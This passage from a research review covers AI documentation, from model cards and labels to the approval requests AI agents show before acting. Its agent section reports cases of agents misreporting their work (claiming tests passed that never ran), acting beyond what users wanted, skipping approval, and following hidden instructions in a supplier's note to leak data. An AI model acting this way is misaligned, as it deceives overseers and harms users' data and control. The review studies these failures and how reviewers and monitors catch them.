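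| Find out whether a model was trained on a particular book | A way to search the training data for that book | No |
| Check whether the data represent a population | A random sample or the full dataset | No |

The EU summaries mostly confirm this. An author can't tell from OpenAI's summary whether her book was in the training data, and she couldn't even if OpenAI had answered every question well. But if a model was trained on a public dataset and the developer names the dataset and its version, anyone can download it and search for the book. A written description then gives much the same access as the search tool that Shen and colleagues recommend, and the developer doesn't have to build one.

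More information about data would still not achieve some goals. Shen and colleagues note that developers can train a fair model on unrepresentative data by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and can end up with an unfair model even when the data is representative. Someone worried about discrimination would learn more from test results broken down by group, which were the central idea of the original model card.

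The EU has done better on enforcement than California, where Shen and colleagues found that AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. The state's attorney general can probably act under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals would have to show that they lost money because a company failed to disclose something, which is much harder than showing that it used their work. A developer might reasonably prefer the small risk of a penalty to the larger risk that an honest disclosure would help someone sue for copyright infringement.

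The burst of EU summaries around 2 August 2026 suggests that a named regulator and large fines can get companies to publish, but they don't ensure that what companies publish is true. *Recital 108*, in the AI Act's introductory text, instructs the AI Office to monitor whether companies have met the duty without checking their training data work by work. The Dublin researchers can't check the data themselves. An employee would be far more likely than a reader to expose a company that falsely answered "no" to the question about user data, so the office's whistleblower channel may matter more than its template.

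Food labels, which inspired much of this documentation, have the same weakness. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Claims about training data are harder to check than food labels, because inspectors can buy and test food, but nobody can reliably reconstruct a training dataset from the finished model.

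It is too early to judge the impact of the EU summaries, but Shen and colleagues give reasons to expect little response from ordinary consumers. Disclosures often overwhelm people. An American home loan, for example, can involve 50 different forms. Companies may also respond in unintended ways. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects the company against an accusation of concealment but leaves copyright holders no better informed.

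Shen and colleagues therefore want disclosures to serve journalists, academics and charities, who can interpret them for everyone else. The Dublin grades are an early example. Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four organisations that had published summaries by January. The Apertus team met them, accepted the criticisms and promised to address them next time. The summary for the next version, Apertus v1.5, kept the A+ for usefulness but fell from an A to a B+ for transparency.

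Changing how companies choose their data would achieve more than improving the form, but it depends partly on whether customers have an alternative. A design studio that wants to avoid copyright disputes can choose Bria's image generator, which was trained only on licensed data, according to its summary. A newspaper that wants a leading chatbot trained the same way may find that none exists.

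## Do people read these documents and act on them?

People usually read a model card or datasheet when a researcher gives them one, and reading it seems to help some of them notice problems. There is very little evidence that they then make better decisions. Most studies have measured downloads, trust or what people say about a document, and few have checked whether anyone chose the right model.

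### New cards for 42 models

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether a better card changes how much people use a model. They selected 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face but had no card, or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. For comparison, the team randomly chose 92 similar models and left them as they were.

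Some of these models had far more downloads than others, so the researchers divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average. A rise from 2,000 a week to 2,200 counts the same as a rise from 200 to 220. They then used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the three weeks before the new cards with the three weeks after.

Their equation splits a model's downloads into four parts: the starting level of the comparison group, any gap between the two groups at the start, the change over time that both groups share, and the extra change in the models with new cards. The last part is the estimated effect of the cards, calculated as the change in downloads for the models with new cards minus the change for the comparison group. Subtracting removes anything that affects all models equally, such as a quiet week, but the method still assumes that the two groups would have changed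 by the same amount without the new cards.

The team uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, to check whether the results were consistent, but they were not. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Batch | Models given a card | Change in their weekly downloads | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (week of 7 November) | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
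| Second (week of 14 November) | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

The new cards made no visible difference to downloads in the larger batch. In the smaller one, chance alone would produce a gap as big as the one between the groups about one time in a hundred. The paper's conclusion that cards moderately increase downloads therefore depends on the 16 models in the smaller batch. Averaged over all 42 models, the increase was about 12%.

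Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were looking for models. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so the holiday doesn't explain why only one batch gained. They also acknowledge that the sample was small and recommend larger randomised studies.

Even a reliable increase in downloads wouldn't show that people made better choices. A new card may make a model easier to run, and a developer can copy the sample code without reading the limitations. A good card should also lead some people to decide against a model. If a hospital learns from a card that a model has never been tested on children and chooses another one, the card was useful, but the experiment would record a lost download. The link between popularity and longer cards doesn't show better choices either, since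 developers may write longer cards for models that are already popular.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Datasheets are supposed to help engineers notice ethical problems in data they did not collect. Boyd (2020) tested this in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* with 23 people who worked with or were studying machine learning. In the assignment, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces in its security footage, then to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 photographs to consider as training data. Boyd had picked the photographs so that about 89% showed people who looked white and 71% showed people who looked male.

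Participants had about 25 minutes to explore the material and make a plan while thinking aloud. Boyd also gave 11 of them, chosen at random, a datasheet for the photographs. It disclosed that the pictures came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their use. Ten of the 11 read at least some of the datasheet without encouragement. Three exclaimed at its length and looked at something else, but came back when they had questions about the data.

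Boyd recorded when each person first mentioned an ethical problem.

| First mention of an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview afterwards, before any question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In reply to a direct question about ethics or law | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

This is encouraging, but the groups were small. Even if the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. Only four of the seven people in the top row were reading the datasheet when they raised their first problem, while the others were looking at the photographs or the assignment. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing.

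One participant, an engineer, skipped through several answers in a datasheet, joking about not caring who was in the pictures, then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's possible impact on those people. The answer was no. "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable", the engineer said, and began to wonder whether the photographs were private. A blank field might not have had that effect, so datasheet authors have good reason to write "no" when that is the answer.

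Boyd learned less about how the datasheet affected decisions. Four participants, all of whom had a datasheet, considered replacing the photographs with another dataset. Otherwise, participants reached very different conclusions. Some wanted to correct the imbalance by using equal numbers from each group, while others wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers. One participant with a datasheet thought it better to flag some innocent shoppers than to miss a thief. Boyd did not grade the plans, and nobody built the software, so the study can't show whether the datasheet would have led to a fairer system.

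Everyone without a datasheet also mentioned at least one problem by the end of the interview. Boyd suggests that just asking engineers about ethical problems could help a lot, though they might soon answer "no" automatically if the question comes up at every meeting. Asking a well-timed question takes much less work than writing a datasheet. But engineers can't learn from the question where the photographs came from, so it works only for problems that they can recognise from what they already know.

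### Analysts who could not tell what the model did

Many people who use models at work have less training than Boyd's engineers. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) studied 20 analysts who used machine learning in their jobs but had no degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science. They worked in fields such as finance, insurance and education. Each looked through a Hugging Face card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative.

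Almost half of the participants couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general tool for classifying text, and one mistook a dataset's name for the model's. Three others answered correctly but weren't confident. People who don't know what a model is for are unlikely to be able to judge whether its limitations matter.

Part of the trouble was that the information was split between two cards, one for an earlier model and one for the version adapted to this task. The wording was another obstacle. Crisan and colleagues had already interviewed ten experts, and all of them doubted that a non-expert would understand a standard card or know how to act on it.

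The researchers then showed the analysts an interactive card for the same program. The card began with a short summary in plain language and hid the technical details until the reader asked for them. Analysts could type in their own sentences, upload data, and see how well the program performed on text that mentioned particular groups, such as women or veterans. A warning appeared if a group had too few examples for the result to be reliable.

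Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand than the standard one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. The comparison was biased towards the interactive card, because everyone saw it second, with a demonstration, when they already knew something about the program. Still, some of the features they liked, such as the layout and the clear language, don't need interactivity, and an author could add them to a standard card in an afternoon.

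Neither card helped much with ethics. The interactive card included ready-made sentences for testing how the model treats different groups, but most analysts preferred to type their own, and only four thought such features could start a discussion. One asked how anybody was supposed to know which uses were "unintended". Another took "bias" to mean a technical fault in how a model fits its training data, and did not connect it with discrimination. The only warning on many Hugging Face cards is that the model may be biased, which a reader like this would not understand as a warning about discrimination.

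Readers also have limited patience. One analyst would give up after 30 to 40 seconds if the information was hard to find. OpenAI's longest system card takes two hours to read, so it is clearly not meant for readers like this analyst.

### Labels, trust and understanding

Labels are for people who would never open a model card. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested the Digital Trust Label on 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. A company can display this Swiss certificate after an outside audit of its product against 35 criteria. The label shows that the product passed but, unlike a nutrition label, doesn't list any figures.

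Participants chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as diagnosing an illness or screening job applicants. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. After learning about the label, they rated the same two uses again, this time assuming the AI had earned the label.

| Average rating | Before the label | With the label |
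|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 |

All four ratings rose by small to medium amounts. But the same people gave ratings before and after seeing a label, and there was no control group. Some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed the researchers expected it. The AI systems were also imaginary, so there was no correct level of trust to compare the ratings with.

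The researchers separately interviewed 12 people and found that their understanding of the label's four categories varied. Eleven roughly understood what "security" covered, but only two understood "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment of users and a ban on price discrimination based on their data. Survey respondents rated that category's importance at 81 out of 100, but they may well have been valuing something the label doesn't certify.

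Some interviewees pointed out that the label doesn't cover accuracy and worried that it could produce "blind trust". Its "reliability" category includes keeping the service running, but a patient who saw that word on a diagnostic tool could easily assume that the diagnoses were usually right.

Other research on labels has had mixed results. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally had no effect on trust, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals to offer verification of the system, but they understood verification seals least.

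Labels may matter most when people are undecided and less when they already strongly trust or distrust a system, according to a review of the evidence by Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging the Communication Gap*. The Swiss results fit this theory, since the biggest gains were for high-stakes uses, where trust started near the middle of the scale. They also fit a simpler explanation, that ratings already close to 70 had less room to rise.

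A label may also backfire. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, summarises an experiment in which people's trust fell more sharply when a certified system proved unreliable than when an uncertified one did, because they had expected more of the certified one. If this second-hand account is right, people eventually reached a sensible view of the system, but only after using it and seeing it fail.

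### More trust can mean worse decisions

Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Suppose an employer is considering ten programs for screening job applicants, three of which treat older applicants unfairly. If all ten carry a label that makes the employer more willing to use them, the label promotes the three unfair programs as much as the others. The label helps only if the auditors withhold it from those three and the employer notices that it is missing. A survey about trust in an imaginary program tests neither condition.

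A better approach is to give people products of differing quality and see which they choose. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) did this in a simulated market for AI products. The researchers varied how much information people received and compared their choices with those of a perfectly rational buyer. This comparison can show whether disclosure helps people pick good products or only makes them buy more. The experiment would be worth repeating with real model cards, which are longer and vaguer than the information in a simulation.

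Professionals also like labels, though this evidence, too, is mostly about what they say. Fischer and colleagues showed 16 people, from a student to the head of a start-up, labels for two image-recognition models. The labels imitated the European Union's energy labels and showed the trade-off between a model's performance and the resources it uses. Interviewees also saw a research paper, a Hugging Face model card, a blog article and other documents about one of the models.

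The interviewees liked how much simpler the label was. One compared it to shopping for a washing machine and called it very consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". Another liked that it led to a decision immediately. That helps to narrow down a long list, but a fast decision could easily be a bad one if the label leaves out whatever matters most for the job. Seeing the labels also prompted interviewees to pay more attention to energy use. Fischer had helped to invent the labels, and five of the 16 interviewees had worked with at least one of the researchers, so the group was probably inclined to be favourable.

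### Who are the readers?

More is known about engineers than about other readers of these documents, and engineers often write them too. Heger and colleagues point out that machine learning practitioners both create and use datasets, and that little research has examined whether the proposed forms of documentation meet their needs. Engineers can test a model themselves if its card is poor, but managers deciding whether to pay for it and patients whose scans it will analyze usually can't.

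In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should plan their disclosures around the decisions readers face. Investors need to know about financial risk, governments about effects on society, and civil society groups about harm to people. A table of test scores may help a customer but is unlikely to mean much to an investor. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on disclosure, and the article has no data on who reads which documents. Still, the original proposals are weak on this point, because they expected one short document to serve engineers, buyers, regulators and the public.

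Inside companies, cards may be most useful for explaining a model to someone else. Without being asked, 18 of the 20 analysts in the study by Crisan and colleagues described how the interactive card would help them share information. One wanted to send it to colleagues who asked in meetings what a model did. Another called it a "godsend" for getting approval to introduce a machine learning tool, which normally takes many steps. A third expected to have six or seven cards open at once, mainly to rule models out. These uses are very close to what the inventors of these documents intended, but the analysts were predicting how they would use a prototype, and people often overestimate how much they will use something new.

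### People who read on behalf of others

The clearest examples of people acting on these documents involve specialists who read them on other people's behalf. Criticisms from researchers in Dublin led the Apertus team to promise improvements, and the Midas Project made a complaint about OpenAI.

Researchers who compare datasets are another such group. *TEDI* (2025) sets out indicators for judging how ethically a dataset was made, and applies them to the documentation of datasets that combine material such as sound and pictures. The documents were hard to compare because their templates focus on different ethical questions. Specialists can cope with that better than shoppers could, but even they can't compare two datasets on consent if only one of the templates covers it.

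Regulators have begun to act on missing documents. The EU's AI Office, for example, contacted developers that had no training-data summary. Journalists have also reported on missing documents, but there are no figures on how often they use the contents of a card in a story.

Public audits have a better record of changing products than these documents do. Crisan and colleagues cite research in which companies named in a public audit reduced bias in their systems more than other companies did. In such audits, outsiders test the product and publish the results, so the company can't leave out unfavorable ones. A good model card could still save auditors time by listing the groups and conditions the company never tested.

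None of the experiments with cards, datasheets or labels studied hospital buyers, regulators or journalists making real decisions. None measured whether reading the documents reduced wrong diagnoses for patients or unfair rejections for applicants. A hospital network could start to fill this gap the next time it buys software. It could give half of its purchasing teams the model cards for the competing products and the other half only the usual sales material, then test every product on the network's own patient records to see which teams chose well.

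## What standard forms describe an AI agent's proposed actions, and how do they perform?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands or sending messages. Before taking a risky action, many agents must describe it and wait for approval. The description serves much the same purpose as a model card, but it covers a single action, and the user may have only seconds to read it. Today's approval requests have few fixed fields, and users approve almost every request. In the most relevant experiment so far, a fuller request reduced approvals of unsafe actions from 55% to 24%, but people took twice as long to decide.

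### What agents show before they act

In Manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's guide for developers shows that the contents of the request depend on the type of action.

| Action | Fields in the request |
|---|---|
| Run a command | The command, a description, a time limit |
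| Create a file | The file's location, its contents |
| Edit a file | The file's location, the old text, the new text |

The fields are fixed, but the agent writes the entries, and some are more trustworthy than others. The command accurately shows the action because the computer runs it as written, though the user may not understand it. The description is free text that doesn't affect what the computer does, so it can be wrong without anything failing. Software supplies some other details. For example, when an organisation's rules require approval, Anthropic's software adds the standard reason "Your organization requires approval for this tool". No field in the table covers how much data a command will affect or whether it can be undone.

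Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI models to other software. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes four yes-or-no fields in which a tool's supplier can declare, for instance, that the tool only reads data or that it may destroy some. A field left blank defaults to the worst case and so works as a warning, which is a better arrangement than most model cards have. But a supplier can give a false answer, so under the standard, agent software should not trust the answers unless they come from a trusted server.

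Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which it reads the files, explores the project and writes a free-text proposal before starting work. Normally it can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user chooses from a fixed set of replies. They can approve the plan and let the agent proceed in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or send it back with changes. With the first reply, one approval covers a long series of actions that the user may never see.

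Web-browsing agents tend to ask for approval just before they commit the user to something. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were frustrated when it chose between several valid options without consulting them. Someone booking a hotel might therefore approve the payment without having had a say in which room was chosen.

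Approval requirements also vary between products from the same company. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that had a permission setting. They found no way to set permissions in its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, and ChatGPT opened Gmail in that mode without requesting approval.

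Another AI model now often reviews an agent's requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for new interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions before they run. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar option for Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works within limits that the operating system enforces, and a separate reviewer agent decides whether it may exceed them. OpenAI reports that sessions with this option stop for a person about 200 times less often.

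### How makers document their agents

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled the first public database of AI agents in use, *The AI Agent Index*. They found that developers gave ample information about what their agents could do but limited information about safety and risk management, the same imbalance as in model cards. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), documents 30 widely used agents across six categories of information, including autonomy and control.

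An index based on what makers disclose will miss some behaviour. A buyer who knew only the name of the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting would expect Claude to ask before acting, but when Michael and Roesner used that setting, it created an email draft without asking them. The browser's technical log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. When asked, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from the original request.

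### A form for deleting customer records

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. An action form, a fixed template for describing a proposed action, could cover the first two directly.

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent to "clear out old customer records". The agent prepares a command to delete the records of everyone who has not ordered for five years. A form describing this action might look like this.

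| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Command | DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2021-12-01' | Copied from the action |
| Records affected | 48,210 customers and 131,506 linked invoices | Computed by software |
| Reversibility | No undo; latest backup is three days old | Computed by software |
| Purpose | Remove inactive customers, as requested | Written by the agent |
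| Risks | Low, because these customers no longer use the shop | Written by the agent |
| Alternatives | Move the records to an archive | Written by the agent |

The command is the most reliable entry on the form, provided it is the command that actually runs. If the agent changes a date in the command after a manager clicks "approve", the approval should no longer count, so software has to compare the approved command with the one the agent is about to run.

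Software can count the customers before the deletion by searching with the same condition. The form also lists invoices because this shop's database automatically deletes a customer's invoices along with the customer. Neither the command nor the agent mentions the invoices, so the software will find them only if its designers built it to follow links between tables.

Software can look up the date of the last backup to help judge whether an action is reversible, but the date doesn't show whether anyone has tested the backup. Restoring the whole database would also wipe out three days of new orders. A yes-or-no label such as "destructive" is much less useful, because it would be the same for deleting one test record and deleting every customer.

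The stated purpose is only the agent's interpretation of the manager's request. The manager may have meant duplicate records left over from an old system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent deleted branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Printing the manager's original words above the agent's version would make a mismatch easier to spot.

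In the risks field, the agent has overlooked that the shop may need the invoices for its tax records. Like the limitations section of a model card, this field can only contain problems its author has noticed. The agent is also poorly suited to fill it in. OpenAI says it uses a separate reviewer because the main agent is trained to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle.

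The alternatives field is useful because the archive would probably satisfy the manager at much less risk. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) recommends a similar "confidence card" for proposed code changes, listing the plan, key assumptions, alternatives considered and known edge cases. It recommends this because it found that changes rejected for poor design often lacked any explanation of the reasoning. But an agent can make its own proposal look better by listing only weak alternatives, much as a model card can mislead through selective emphasis.

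A careful manager could still catch the problem by comparing two entries, since a deletion that includes 131,506 invoices is hard to reconcile with a "low" risk rating. The manager could not make that comparison with only the agent's text.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure in an earlier Anthropic post was 93%. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

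Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Even OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't tire, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Finding out whether people are paying attention requires slipping in a request they should refuse.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated reviewer blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

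The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own files, since nothing valuable was at stake. Anthropic also sells the product and used the study to justify changing its default. But even if people were three times as careful with their own work, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the automated reviewer let 17% through. It usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

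### Plans look convincing

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They probably do, but the two rates measure different things, because rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes. A user may reject a safe plan just to add a feature.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. The study gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as setting an alarm, booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. An agent running on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, wrote a step-by-step plan for each task. Three plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, some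 could do both, and the rest could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome.

Among participants who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the correct plans, and the same share trusted the flawed ones. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, because one of them still led to the right result more than 70% of the time. But the plan for a currency exchange put two trades into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. That plan failed for all of these participants, although more than four in five had trusted it.

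Editing didn't make people better judges. It slightly improved the currency plan but lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from about 92% without editing to below 80% with it. Checking individual actions helped in one task, a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. An itinerary with the wrong dates is easier to recognise than a missing step in a plan that reads well. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, the success rate rose from 6% to 23% when they could correct each action.

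An agent may not follow its plan, even when the plan is correct. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans with the logs of real coding sessions and found that agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. This was often harmless, and sessions that strayed further from the plan were no more likely to need human corrections later. But if a user approved a plan because it included a backup, and the agent skipped the backup, the approval is little evidence that the user would have accepted what the agent did.

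### Do fuller requests lead to better decisions?

The most direct test of the contents of a request is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which examines actions that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can see the problem only by finding out where the file's contents came from.

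Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about such requests, half of which were unsafe. Each person saw one of four designs.

| What the request contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
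| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last design, software combined the relevant events into a short statement, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the evidence. None of it relied on the agent's own account of its work.

Adding facts accounted for most of the improvement. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain because only 20 people saw each design. After adjustment, the difference between the last two designs ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about four points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with each of those two designs.

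The fuller designs also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. A developer who sees 100 requests in a day would spend about 55 minutes on them with the last design and 27 minutes with the short description. People in ordinary work see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, so they would probably be less alert.

The software behind the form also has to be right. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. Hossain and colleagues kept "unknown" separate from "safe" so that gaps in the record stay visible. A missed violation is more dangerous than an "unknown" result, because the reviewer sees a confident summary that leaves out the crucial connection.

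Other studies tested structured displays on records of work that an agent had already done. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about an agent's activity 38% faster with a structured view than with a standard dashboard. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

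None of these experiments gave one group a form with headings and another the same information in a paragraph. They support showing users more facts, but they don't show that fixed fields are better than good prose.

### How accurately do agents describe their own actions?

The largest body of evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposals to change a program's code. Each one includes a written description for whoever decides whether to accept it, and this description closely resembles an action form. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests written by five agents. They scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether files of the types it mentioned had changed, and whether its language suited the task.

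By this measure, 1.7% of the descriptions badly mismatched the code. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for another agent, Devin. The true rates may be higher, because the measure detected only 55% of the clear mismatches in a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

Gong and colleagues also classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes the agent had not made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or boilerplate, such as a note that the agent was starting work. Some of the false claims were probably statements of intent that nobody updated when the work failed. An action form could become false in the same way, since the agent has to write it before acting.

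People accepted 115 (28.3%) of the proposals with seriously misleading descriptions into their software, compared with 80.0% of the rest. They may have noticed the false descriptions, or the code may have been worse.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports more favourable results. It used language models to compare descriptions with code and found that agents' descriptions were at least as close to the code as people's. However, this kind of measure is better at detecting a shared topic than a false statement. When Gong and colleagues tried a similar method, only 8% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches.

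Agents' reports on finished work leave out most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 coding sessions and found that the final report mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is inevitable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a report made about four claims. Some reports also contained false claims, which are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" although, according to the log, it had only run text searches on the test files. Another reported creating a pull request, but the log contained no such action.

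The researchers checked 99 of the claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and found support in the logs for only 36. These were difficult cases, so the share of all claims without support is probably lower. A language model that checked the same claims accepted 66 of the 99. A company that uses one AI model to check another's forms could let many false statements through. For a claim such as "All tests pass", it would be safer to have software copy the result from the test run, or enter "not run" if there was no run.

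Anthropic's experience with its automated reviewer is also a reason for caution about free text. The company shows the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations and its tools' results. When Anthropic left both in, the reviewer became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The company thinks the agent's framing may have influenced the decision, though the longer record may also have been harder to follow. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the reviewer blocked things that people had plainly asked for.

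An agent can also give a false description because someone misinformed it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

A model that believed those instructions might have filled in an action form with "simulated company" under the systems affected and "none" under risks. A human reviewer given the same briefing would have had little reason to object. Software that checked the network connection could have shown that the target was on the public internet, unless its designers had also built in the assumption that the target was simulated.
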